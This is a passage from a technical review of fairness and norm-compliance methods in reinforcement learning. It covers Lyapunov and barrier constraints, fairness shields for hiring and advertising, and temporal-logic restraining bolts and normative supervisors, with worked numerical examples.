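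Their own method, ELBERT, beat Yu and colleagues' method in this version. It narrowed the gap largely by reducing incidents at the worst-served site while letting them increase at the best-served one, although the program missed fewer incidents overall. In a harder vaccination task, where people can lose their immunity, Yu and colleagues' method left a relatively large gap.

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested Yu and colleagues' method on the same three kinds of task. They measured short-term fairness over a window of recent decisions, and long-term fairness by how similar the groups' credit scores, incident rates or health had become.

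In lending, Yu and colleagues' method kept the short-term gap in approval rates below 0.1, but the gap in credit scores widened over time. For inspections, it came closest to giving every site equal attention, but its long-term fairness and reward were among the worst. For vaccination, it had the best short-term fairness and the lowest reward.

Both papers were promoting a rival method, and Hu and colleagues judged Yu and colleagues' method partly on goals it was not designed for, such as equalising credit scores. Still, the tests make it hard to argue that the original results would hold in other settings.

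### The missing history and the missing future

Xu and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that Yu and colleagues treat the gap as a function of the current state, when it depends on the whole history of decisions. They add that Yu and colleagues' method considers only whether the gap widens at the next step.

State augmentation resolves the objection about history, at least in principle. If the state includes two counters per site, one for incidents and one for discoveries, it determines the gap. Ten sites need only 20 counters, which a neural network can easily take as inputs.

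But the program needs the counters as input. In Yu and colleagues' lending task, its input is only the applicant's credit score and group, and in the vaccination task it is only everybody's current health, so the program cannot determine which group has fallen behind. It can still learn a fixed rule that keeps the rates close on average, which may be why the method worked in these simulations, but it cannot correct a gap that arises by chance. Hu and colleagues gave their program a record of recent observations in the inspection task, which partly solves the problem.

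Counters do not address the objection that the method is short-sighted. Suppose the gap is 0.20, and moving inspectors would widen it to 0.22 this week but shrink it to 0.05 within a month. The decrease-in-violation term penalises the move this week and does not reward it for the later improvement, yet it imposes no penalty for leaving the gap at 0.20 forever. The threshold term shrinks once the gap does, but the formula applies that change to later actions, not to the move that caused the improvement.

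Chow and colleagues also check one step at a time, but their Lyapunov function includes the expected cost of the rest of the run, so their one-step condition can limit the total cost. The gap so far includes no estimate of what will happen in the rest of the run.

### Using a forecast of the final gap

Counters and a forecast could be combined using only the definitions above, though this method does not come from any of the papers discussed here. If the state also includes the counters and the time left, and the only cost is the absolute gap in discovery rates at the end of the run, then the expected total cost is the expected final gap. The problem is then an ordinary CMDP, so Chow and colleagues' condition applies.

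Suppose the existing rota leaves an expected final gap of 0.06, the limit is 0.10 and the run lasts 20 steps. The slack is then $(0.10-0.06)/20 = 0.002$ per step. The program could let the gap widen this week as long as its forecast of the final gap rose by no more than 0.002.

However, the limit would apply only to the average gap at the end of a run, so the gap could still be large midway through. An agency that cared about the whole period could instead assign a cost to the gap at each step.

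The agency would still need both a starting policy that meets the limit and an accurate forecast. Kushwaha and Biron list these among the open problems for Lyapunov methods. Many methods assume a safe starting policy, and neural networks can learn Lyapunov functions that appear valid on the training data but fail in situations outside it. This is a particular worry for inspections because a new policy changes the incident rates, which creates situations that the old records do not cover.

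The review describes several ways of using Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, such as adding them to the reward, training a network to satisfy the Lyapunov condition, or correcting each action before the program takes it. Its table of more than 20 studies includes pendulums, robots, vehicles and an electricity grid, but no fairness problems. One recent approach in aerospace control derives a Lyapunov function from a simplified physical model and tracks how far the real system departs from that model. An inspection agency has no comparable physics to start from, so it would have to use its own records to estimate how factories respond to visits, and those records leave out the incidents that its inspectors missed.

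## Barriers and shields for hiring and advertising decisions

Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov condition limits only an average, whereas a barrier function can protect every run. It assigns each state $s$ a number $h(s)$ that is zero or more exactly when the state is permitted. For a bank whose reserves must not fall below 8% of its loans, $h$ could be the reserve percentage minus 8. The program then takes only actions that satisfy

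$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

If $h(s_t)$ is at least zero, so is the right-hand side, and the next state is therefore permitted. The same argument applies to each later step, so a run that starts in a permitted state never leaves the permitted set. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026), which applies barriers to generative models, relies on the same induction. If the next state is random, the condition has to hold for every possible next state.

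*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) states the condition as a limit on how far $h$ may fall in one step, which is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its present value. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a bank with reserves of 12% has $h = 4$ and may go down to $h = 3$, which is 11%. At 8%, its reserves may not fall at all. If a shock has pushed them to 6%, then $h = -2$ and the next value must be at least −1.5, so the condition also forces a gradual recovery.

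### A barrier for the gap between groups

Suppose approval rates in groups A and B may differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the state includes the counters described earlier, a natural choice is $h(s) = 0.10 - |\text{gap}|$. Let $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose the bank has approved 50% of A's applicants and 46% of B's. The gap is 4 points, so $h$ is 6 points and may fall to 3, which allows a gap of up to 7. Whether the bank may approve the next applicant from A depends on how many came before:

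| A's approvals so far | A's rate after one more | Gap | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 54.5% | 8.5 points | No |
| 10 of 20 | 52.4% | 6.4 points | Yes |
| 100 of 200 | 50.2% | 4.2 points | Yes |

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, state the general rule that the $t$-th decision can move a running average by at most $1/t$. Early decisions can therefore change the gap a lot, and sometimes every available decision breaks the limit. Suppose A's rate is 50% and the bank has approved one of B's two applicants, so the gap is zero. If the next applicant comes from B, B's rate becomes either 33% or 67%, and the gap is 17 points either way.

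*Using Dynamic Safety Margins* (2024) calls a function like this $h$ a "candidate" barrier. It is easy to make $h$ positive in the right places, but a valid barrier also needs an available action that keeps the system inside the permitted set. If no policy can keep the system inside that set, the set has no valid barrier. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of infeasibility among the open problems for methods that enforce barriers strictly.

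The bank could avoid such dead ends from the first application only by ignoring merit, as with the nine applicants from group A in the first section. If the groups apply alternately and the bank approves the first applicant, it has to approve the first 18, nine from each group, because a single rejection would open a gap of more than 10 points.

A burn-in period solves this by suspending the limit until enough people have applied. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano and colleagues prove that a program can keep a group's approval rate inside a band of width $w$ once the group has at least $1/w$ applicants, which is 10 for a 10-point band and 20 for a 5-point band. For a band from 30% to 40%, the program can approve $0.3n$ of the first $n$ applicants, rounded up, which gives 3 of 10, 4 of 11 and 4 of 12. If both groups stay in the same band, as in the section on lending, the gap between their approval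 rates is at most $w$.

With fewer applicants, the target may be arithmetically impossible. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, give the example of a target between 60% and 70%. After four candidates, the nearest possible rates are 50% and 75%. The target is possible after five candidates (3 of 5) and six (4 of 6), but not after seven. They point out that the length of the burn-in is also a value judgement, since a college might reasonably wait two years before assessing a new admissions rule. A limit that starts wide and tightens in proportion to $1/t$ could replace the burn-in. *Algorithmic Fairness* shows that such a limit is always enforceable for a single running average.

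### Barriers in fairness research

Barrier functions come from the control of machines and are rarely applied to fairness. *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering for Safe, Fair, and Efficient Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses a barrier for safety, replacing an unsafe control input with the nearest safe one. A closer case is *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who study a service such as ride-hailing, where an operator sets one price for everybody and some users are more sensitive to price than others. The operator must keep the queue within capacity and an "unfairness index" below a limit.

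Here too the barrier enforces the capacity limit. The fairness limit applies to an index, the share of demand lost because users give up waiting, averaged over a recent period. This index depends directly on the price, so the operator can enforce the limit by restricting the price and needs no barrier. The index does not compare groups, so everyone who leaves could come from the same one. Even so, under this limit the price that earns the most revenue may have to fall when demand is heavy, whereas ordinary surge pricing would raise it and drive out price-sensitive users.

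For gaps between groups, shields serve the same purpose as a barrier. A shield is a separate program that monitors decisions and changes those that would break a requirement. It can check more than one step ahead, so it can avoid situations where every available decision would break a requirement.

### The bilingual hiring team

Cano and colleagues illustrate fairness shields with a company in a country with two official languages, A and B. The company is hiring a customer service team in which the numbers of A speakers and B speakers may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. Candidates apply one at a time. For each candidate, a screening program recommends hiring or rejecting and sets a penalty for changing that recommendation. The penalty is high for clear cases and low for borderline ones. The shield receives the candidate's language, the recommendation and the penalty, and makes the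 final decision.

The shield has to meet the 10% limit at the end of every possible run. Among the ways of doing so, it chooses the one with the lowest expected total cost. Let $v_k(n)$ be the lowest expected cost when $k$ candidates are still to come and the counters read $n$. At the end, with $k = 0$,

$$v_0(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the team meets the limit,} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

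and before that,

$$v_k(n) = \sum_x \theta(x)\, \min\big\{\, v_{k-1}(n_{\text{follow}}),\;\; c + v_{k-1}(n_{\text{override}}) \,\big\} .$$

Here $\theta(x)$ is the probability that the next candidate has the language, recommendation and cost given by $x$; $c$ is the cost in $x$; and $n_{\text{follow}}$ and $n_{\text{override}}$ are the counters after the shield follows or overrides the recommendation. The shield works backwards from the end and avoids any decision that could lead to an unfair ending, because such an ending has infinite cost.

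Suppose both languages are equally common, the program recommends half of each group, and an override costs 1 on average. The company has hired six A speakers and five B speakers, and one candidate remains. The difference between the groups is 1 in 11 hires, or 9%, which is acceptable. If the last candidate is an A speaker whom the program recommends, hiring them would make the difference 2 in 12, or 17%, so the shield must override the recommendation. In every other case it can follow the recommendation. An override therefore has a probability of one quarter, and the expected cost is 0.25.

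One step earlier, five people from each group have been hired and two candidates are left. An A speaker arrives with a recommendation to hire. Following it adds no penalty now but an average of 0.25 later. Rejecting the candidate adds a penalty of $c$ now and none later, because with five hires from each group any last decision is acceptable. The shield therefore keeps the recommendation for a strong candidate with $c = 1$ but overrides it for a borderline one with $c = 0.1$, although hiring that person would not have broken the limit.

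If a team has five A speakers and four B speakers with one candidate left, the difference is already 11%. If the last candidate is an A speaker, neither hiring nor rejecting them would bring the difference within the limit. This state therefore has an infinite expected cost, and the shield prevents the team from reaching it.

Counters make this calculation feasible. When a rule compares two groups' approval rates over 100 applicants, there are $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{60}$, because each applicant can belong to either group and be accepted or rejected. But the rule depends only on how many people from each group applied and how many of them the company accepted. These four counters have about 4.6 million possible combinations of values. Cano and colleagues computed such a shield in about a second. A shield for equal opportunity took 1.5 seconds but far more memory, because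 their program needed six counters to track who turned out to be qualified.

The shield also needs an estimate of $\theta$. A poor estimate makes its overrides less efficient, but the limit still holds because the shield accounts for every possible sequence of candidates.

### One deadline or many

The guarantee covers every run, but only at the chosen deadline, and before then the gap can be any size. When the gap is measured in approval rates, a suitable shield always exists, because accepting everybody or rejecting everybody makes the gap zero.

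A company that has to pass a check every quarter needs a guarantee that repeats. Cano and colleagues offer three ways to provide one, and all of them depend on who applies:

- **Reuse the same shield each period.** Each period is fair on its own, but the totals may not be, as with the bank that approved everyone in January and rejected everyone in February. The proof requires equal numbers of relevant applicants from both groups in every period.
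- **Keep both groups' rates in a common band.** The totals then stay in the band too, as in lending, but each group needs at least ten applicants per period for a 10-point band.
- **Compute a new shield each period from the totals so far.** The more people have already applied, the easier this is. If the current gap is zero and the limit is 10 points, 20 applicants from each group in total are enough.

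When the condition for the common band or the recomputed shield can no longer be met, the shield "gives up" (*Towards Responsible AI*) and follows every recommendation until the next period.

Cano and colleagues simulated ten periods of 50 people, drawn at random from standard datasets:

| Shield | Demographic parity: condition held | Demographic parity: limit met | Equal opportunity: condition held | Equal opportunity: limit met |
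|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Common band | 44% | 83% | 4% | 56% |
| Recomputed from totals | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Reusing one shield worked well even though its condition never held. But random sampling gives each period a similar mix of applicants, and the January and February example depends on the mix changing. Recomputing is therefore safer when there is time.

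### How much accuracy the shields cost

For the single-deadline tests, Cano and colleagues used ordinary classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies. They trained the classifiers on data about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, and used methods designed to reduce bias for some of them. Without a shield, more than 40% of runs broke the demographic parity limit and 65% broke the equal opportunity limit, while no shielded run broke either limit.

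With a limit of 10 points, demographic parity shields reduced accuracy by less than 9% on every dataset. Equal opportunity shields reduced it far more. The table compares the loss for the ordinary classifier with the loss from rejecting everyone. Cano and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost with the equal opportunity shield | Accuracy lost by rejecting everybody |
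|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 3% | 3% |
| Adult income | 12% | 12% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 18–19% | 16–17% |
| German Credit | 54–59% | 60% |

The figures are so close that the shields probably rejected nearly everybody, which would also explain why at least a quarter of the shielded runs had a gap of almost exactly zero. A guarantee for every run can be worth very little if the shield has to reject almost everyone to provide it. A likely reason for the rejections is that the shield learns who was qualified only after it has decided, so it must always prepare for a run with a single qualified applicant from one group, like the lone tenth applicant in the first section. Raising the limit to 20 points reduced the loss on German Credit to between 25% and 38%.

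The tests also assume that decisions do not change who applies later or how qualified those applicants are, so they leave out the feedback that made one-round rules unpredictable in lending.

### Energy shields

A shield that acts only at the limit does nothing when the gap is just below it, then takes complete control when the gap reaches it. Energy shields intervene more gradually. Cano and colleagues introduce them with an example in which two companies, A and B, bid equally for advertising space on a website, and each visitor sees one advertisement. Company A's share of the advertisements shown should approach 50% in the long run and stay between 40% and 60% in the meantime.

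The shield tracks A's share so far, the running mean $\mu$. An energy function $\zeta$ is zero at a chosen pivot and rises on both sides like a bowl. If the next choice would move the mean towards the pivot, the shield leaves it alone. If it would move the mean further away, the shield reverses it with probability $\zeta(\mu)$. Take $\zeta(\mu) = 4(\mu - 0.5)^2$:

| A's share so far | Chance of replacing an advertisement for B |
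|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 0% | 100% |

The mean settles at 50% if the website picks A half the time, but if the website is biased, the mean settles between the website's rate and the pivot. If the website picks A with probability $p = 0.3$, then while A's share is below 50% the chance that the next advertisement is A's is $0.3 + 0.7\,\zeta(\mu)$. The mean stops drifting when this chance equals $\mu$, which happens at about 36%. A pivot of 50% therefore does not ensure a long-run share of 50%, or even one inside the tolerated range. For the mean to settle at 50%, the shield would have to replace 29% of B's advertisements when the mean is 50%, so the designer needs a pivot above 50% and a different function.

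Cano and colleagues prove that the mean converges to this settling point with probability one if $p$ is fixed. The shield can estimate $p$ as it runs. If $p$ keeps changing, the mean may never settle, but a steep enough function still keeps it within a range. For the function above, A's long-run share stays between 25% and 75% even if the website always picks the same company.

The short-run guarantee is that, with high probability, the mean stays in the tolerated range at all times after the burn-in. This is much stronger than guaranteeing a high probability at each time separately. For example, a company with a 5% chance of failing each monthly check has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year, if the checks are independent.

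The formula behind the short-run guarantee gives a very loose bound. For the unbiased website, it bounds the chance of being outside the 40–60% range at advertisement $t$ by $2e^{-t/3200}$. This bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until about the 2,200th advertisement, and it doesn't fall to 5% until about the 11,800th. By comparison, with no shield, the share of heads after 100 tosses of a fair coin would be outside the range only 3.5% of the time. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the early probabilities exactly and use the formula only for later times. Since a steeper function never increases the chance of a violation, their program can search for the least steep one that meets the target.

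One experiment compared energy shields with two of the older periodic shields on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 people per run. The tolerated gap in approval rates was 15 percentage points, and the desired long-run gap was 7.5 percentage points.

| Average over all combinations | Energy shield | Same shield reused | Recomputed from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
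| Gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Decisions changed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest final gap, but it changed about four times as many decisions as the recomputed shield, which also kept the gap within 15 points. If the law requires only the 15-point limit, the recomputed shield meets it while changing fewer decisions. The energy shield is more suitable when the organisation wants the gap to keep shrinking.

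### Overriding one applicant because of others

In the hiring example, the shield rejected the last A speaker, whom the program had recommended, because the company had already hired six A speakers and five B speakers. If the previous hire had been a B speaker, the same person would have got the job. The earlier borderline candidate lost a job partly because of people who had not yet applied. Both could reasonably object that a decision about them should depend on their own merits.

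A shield can reject a good candidate while the company still has vacancies, so its overrides cannot all be defended by replying that jobs run out and earlier applicants therefore always affect later ones. A better reply is that the program's recommendations may be biased, in which case some overrides correct a mistake. But the shield has no way to identify which ones do. It balances the totals using whoever applies next, so the person who benefits from an override is usually not the person whom the bias harmed.

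The cost of overriding the classifier gives candidates some protection. *Towards Responsible AI* uses the classifier's confidence as the cost, so overrides fall mainly on borderline cases. But an unfair ending has infinite cost, so the shield will still reject an outstanding candidate if nothing else can meet the limit. The recomputed shields lost most of their accuracy in the early periods, when each decision moves the totals most.

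With an energy shield, nobody faces certain rejection just for applying when the gap reaches a threshold. But whether the shield overrides the decision about a particular person depends on a random draw, which is harder to justify to that person. The probability of an override also doesn't depend on merit, so the shield is as likely to reverse a clear decision as a nearly even one, although *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that reversing a clear decision is a larger intervention.

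Cano and colleagues suggest that where people make the final decision, a shield could adjust the program's recommendations before anyone sees them. A recruiter could then overrule the rejection of an outstanding candidate, but would also need to see the original recommendation, and each override would weaken the guarantee.

The objection is much weaker in advertising. Companies A and B compete for every visitor, and each cares about its share of the total, so a company that loses one placement because of the shield can gain another later. A job applicant usually gets only one decision, so a balanced total does not help someone who was rejected because of the shield.

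## Legal and social norms written in temporal logic

The fairness norms discussed so far limit a number, such as a share or a gap between two rates. Many legal and social norms concern the order of events instead. A bank has to answer a complaint before a deadline, for example, and a driver who dents a parked car has to leave a note. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for writing such trajectory constraints precisely. It adds a few operators to ordinary statements that are true or false at each step:

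- $\Box p$ ("always $p$") requires $p$ to be true at every step from now on.
- $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$") requires $p$ to be true now or at some later step.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ ("$p$ until $q$") requires $q$ to become true at some step and $p$ to be true at every step before it.

Suppose a robot delivers medicine in a hospital. The prohibition "never enter the isolation room" is $\Box\neg\text{room}$, where $\neg$ means "not". For the deadline "once a ward orders medicine, deliver it before noon", it is easier to describe how the robot breaks the rule:

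$$\Diamond\big(\text{order} \wedge (\neg\text{delivered}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{noon})\big).$$

In words, a ward places an order at some step, and no delivery follows before noon. The formula also settles cases that the English sentence leaves ambiguous. A delivery at the step when noon arrives is late. If the run ends at 11 with the order undelivered, the robot has not broken the rule, because the run never reached noon.

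### How a formula becomes memory

Software can translate any LTL formula about finite runs into a finite automaton that reads the events one by one. The deadline needs three states:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No open order | A ward orders medicine | Order open |
| Order open | The robot delivers | No open order |
| Order open | Noon arrives | Deadline missed |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The robot's position alone doesn't determine whether it needs to hurry, so the program adds the automaton's state to the robot's own. This is state augmentation again, with an automaton in place of counters. If the robot has 100 possible positions, it now has 300 combined states. The rule about history becomes a state constraint that the robot must never reach "deadline missed".

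Tracking norms with automata can make the state space very large. Ten norms with three automaton states each would multiply the number of states by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The automaton for a single complicated formula can also be huge, since its number of states may be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### Rewarding compliance

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use such automata to influence an agent from outside. Their restraining bolt, named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do, is a separate program with its own sensors. It tracks the automaton's state, passes it to the agent, and adds a reward when the run so far satisfies the formula.

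The agent doesn't need to observe everything that the rule mentions. In one example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a robot waiter can't recognise guests or remember whom it has served. The bolt can do both, so it can reward the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In the video game Breakout, the agent observed only its paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks and rewarded clearing the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot bricks learned this order in five minutes on a wall of 24 bricks, and one that could only move its paddle had an hour for 20 bricks. The researchers chose these time limits so that training would always find a policy that followed the rule.

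They prove that an ordinary learning algorithm, run on the combined state, can find the policy with the highest total reward. But that total includes the agent's original reward, so the best policy may break a rule if its bonus is too small. They leave the size of the bonus outside the scope of their paper. The bolt is therefore more like the fixed weights from the first section than like a constraint.

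Rewarding compliance causes a further problem when a norm applies only in certain situations. A merchant who never goes near a tree complies with "do not cut wood at a tree" at every step, and collects the bonus each time. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows how this goes wrong in a small game where a merchant gathers ore and wood to sell at a market. The merchant starts in a place where bandits attack. It can fight its way out, or make 15 attempts to escape that all fail and then lose 50 points. Gathering a resource earns 50 points and selling one earns 100, with a discount factor of 0.9.

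| Policy | Discounted reward without the bolt | Steps that earn the compliance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and sell ore only | 75.4 | 10 |
| Gather and sell ore and wood | 143.0 | 9 |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 | 15 |

The merchant leaves the wood alone only if the bonus is above 103.1 per step. But if the bonus is above 60.0, staying with the bandits yields more reward than going to market, so no bonus produces the intended behaviour.

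### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues solve this by reversing the scheme. Their normative restraining bolt tracks a formula that describes a violation of the norm and subtracts a penalty when the run satisfies that formula. In the example, the merchant gains nothing by stalling, so any penalty above 103.1 works.

A formula that begins with "eventually" stays true once it has become true, so without a reset the agent would keep being penalized for one violation until the end of the run, whatever it did. The bolt therefore resets the automaton to its starting state after a forbidden act or a missed deadline. If the norm was to keep something true until a deadline, such as keeping a door locked until morning, the automaton instead returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty still applies.

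### A duty that begins when another is broken

A robot might be given the rule "do not enter the isolation room; if you enter, leave at once". The duty to leave applies only after the robot has broken the prohibition, and logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. A well-known example is that people ought not to kill, but if they do kill, they ought to do it gently.

The obvious translation joins two formulas, using $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step":

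$$\Box\neg\text{room} \;\wedge\; \Box(\text{room} \rightarrow \bigcirc\neg\text{room}).$$

A robot that never enters the room satisfies both halves. Once a robot enters, it has broken the first half and nothing it does afterwards can make the whole formula true, so the duty to leave has no effect. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that, for full compliance, a formula with a contrary-to-duty obligation is equivalent to the same formula without it.

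They also consider weak compliance, which accepts a violation if the agent then fulfils the duty that follows from it. The prohibition then usually has no effect, and the robot may walk in at any time as long as it leaves at once. Weak compliance may suit a contract in which compensation makes up for a breach, but not a rule about killing.

The table compares three runs. The bolt in the last column subtracts 10 each time the robot enters and 20 for each further step it stays.

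| Run | Full compliance | Weak compliance | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Enters and leaves at the next step | No | Yes | 10 |
| Enters and stays for four steps | No | No | 70 |

Only the penalties rank the three runs correctly. A hard prohibition separates permitted runs from forbidden ones but does not rank the forbidden ones. If a program maximises the probability of satisfying the full formula, that probability is zero for every policy once the robot is inside the room, so staying is as good as leaving. The probability is also zero for every policy from the start if the only route to a ward leads through the room.

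Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a "pacifist" merchant, who should avoid dangerous areas but hand over its goods if attacked. Every route from home led through one dangerous area, but the merchant could avoid a second. In the 2022 analysis, the merchant stayed at home under full compliance, while the best path under weak compliance led through both areas. The 2024 bolt penalized the merchant 5 for being in danger and 120 for not handing over its goods during an attack. The merchant crossed the first area, gave up its goods and went around the second, although the dangerous route had more to collect. Without the reset, it would have gone through the second area because it would have received the penalty either way.

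A designer could also keep the violations as separate costs in a CMDP, though Neufeld and colleagues do not do this. The hospital could allow an average of one entry per hundred runs and no overstaying. The limit on entries would have to be high enough to cover times when the robot has no other route.

### Exceptions, permissions and conflicts

Permissions pose a different problem because nobody can violate one. Neufeld and colleagues used this in 2022 to prove that no LTL formula can represent an obligation itself. Suppose a formula $O$ meant "the robot must knock" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would then mean "the robot need not knock", a permission that every run complies with. A run where the robot knocks would make both $O$ and its negation true, a contradiction. LTL can still describe the runs that comply with an obligation, which is enough for many purposes.

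A permission matters when it creates an exception. If the robot may enter the isolation room during a fire, the designer can write the exception into the prohibition as $\Box(\neg\text{fire} \rightarrow \neg\text{room})$. This works, but someone has to find and write in every exception to every norm.

With the bolt, the designer can keep the prohibition unchanged and add a reward that cancels the penalty when an exception applies. If the penalty for entering is 10 points, entering during a fire also earns 10. Neufeld and colleagues did this for a merchant who could cut wood only when carrying none. The penalty for cutting wood was 100 points, the exception returned them, and the merchant cut wood exactly once. The two amounts must match, because if the exception returned 15 points for a penalty of 10, the robot would gain 5 points each time it entered during a fire.

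Norms can also conflict. Suppose the robot must answer every alarm in person, and an alarm sounds in the isolation room. No run can satisfy both rules, so a formula that requires both rejects everything the robot could do. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority and suspend the other in that situation. With the bolt, if the penalty is 30 points for ignoring an alarm and 10 for entering the room, the robot enters and loses 10 points. The robot also has a reason to prevent alarms in that room, if it can.

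When norms conflict, whether an agent should be penalized for violating one depends on the case. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital, and sees no reason to punish the parent. A penalty may be appropriate if the agent's own earlier choices created the conflict.

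### The normative supervisor

That paper builds on the normative supervisor, which Neufeld and others introduced in 2021. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule normally holds but a stronger rule or an exception can defeat it. Suppose a car must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. The norms include definitions too: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. At each step, the supervisor

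1. translates the current situation into facts, such as "the light is red";
2. adds the norms and definitions, and runs a theorem prover to find out which actions they forbid;
3. removes those actions and lets the agent choose among the rest, or, if none is left, offers the ones that violate the norms least.

The supervisor works like a shield with a legal reasoner inside, but it considers only the current step, unlike the hiring shield in the previous section, which plans to the end of the run. Neufeld describes a car on a road that leads through private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, so the car has to turn back, although a compliant route was available from the start.

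Neufeld therefore also uses the supervisor during training, to give the agent a penalty for each forbidden action. The agent keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations. In one version, it first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward among them. The size of the penalty then makes no difference. The test was a tiny Pac-Man game with a single ghost, which Pac-Man was not allowed to eat:

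| How the agent used the supervisor | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| To remove forbidden actions during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| To learn from penalties in training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Removing actions kept the agent within the rule but made it play badly, because it had learned to play without the rule. When trained with penalties instead, it played well but still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both methods, it won the most games and ate almost no ghosts.

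The two uses also differ in how they handle contrary-to-duty obligations. When the supervisor filters actions, it can compare violations, and the pacifist merchant behaved as intended. When it supplies penalties, it only distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones, so a robot that must knock before entering, or at least call out if it does not knock, would receive the same penalty for calling out as for walking in silently.

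The supervisor reasons about definitions and exceptions better than the bolt does, and its conclusions are easier to inspect. But it runs a theorem prover at every step and does not account for deadlines. The bolt looks up the next automaton state in a table and can handle deadlines, but someone has to write a formula for each way of breaking a norm and set a penalty for each.

The 2022 analysis tries to combine the strengths of both by running the logic in advance. An algorithm uses the prover to check every combination of facts for norm violations, then writes an LTL formula that excludes the combinations that violate a norm. Twenty facts produce over a million combinations, but the program has to check them only once. Actions are also a problem, because the formula can describe an action only by its effect on the state. A ban on cutting wood becomes a ban on moving from "at a tree" to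 "at wood", which can also stop the merchant from walking to a neighbouring place where wood already lies.

### Restraining bolts with neural networks

The early bolts stored a table with a value for every combined state, which limited them to small games. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the table with a neural network in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. The network receives 83 features of a Pac-Man game, such as the positions of the ghosts, along with the current state of each automaton. They tried two standard training methods, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), in a maze with two ghosts, where eating a ghost earns 200 points.

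They tested combinations of four norms: eat no ghosts; eating the blue ghost is permitted; eat a ghost before the score reaches 100; and pause for one turn after eating a ghost. The ban on eating ghosts conflicts with the deadline, and the pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The table gives results for the better training method in each case, averaged over 20 separately trained policies:

| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with missed deadline | Games won |
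|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | – | 6% | 83% |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Both, with a pause after eating | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

When the norms conflict, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost before the deadline. The agent trained with PPO came close to this, eating more than one in 5.6% of games. With the pause added, it failed to pause about three times per thousand games. The training method mattered a great deal. With both norms and no pause, the agent trained with DQN won only 18% of its games and missed the deadline in 41%.

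When the ban on eating ghosts was the only norm, the bolt led to fewer violations than two rival methods, under which the agent ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game. Those methods had less training data but needed a hand-made model of the game.

The hardest part was choosing the penalties. An earlier method could calculate them exactly, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small game. It also ranked the norms strictly, which causes problems when accidents are possible. For example, if avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a self-driving car should never leave the garage. Neufeld and colleagues instead search for penalties that score well on a measure, which someone still has to choose. The measure gives important norms more weight but lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations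 of penalties and trained five policies for each combination. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

Learning from the screen image was less successful. A DQN agent learned the ban on eating ghosts, but training failed when the ban was combined with the deadline. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the chance to eat a ghost, and the network did not learn to connect the two. Even in these tests, the program received correct facts about whether Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A real system would have to recognise such events itself, and a mistake could penalise the agent for nothing or let a violation go unnoticed.

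### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives a learning agent an adviser on right and wrong, like the cricket in the story of Pinocchio. The adviser represents several parties with an interest in the agent's behaviour, and these parties argue over whether a norm applies.

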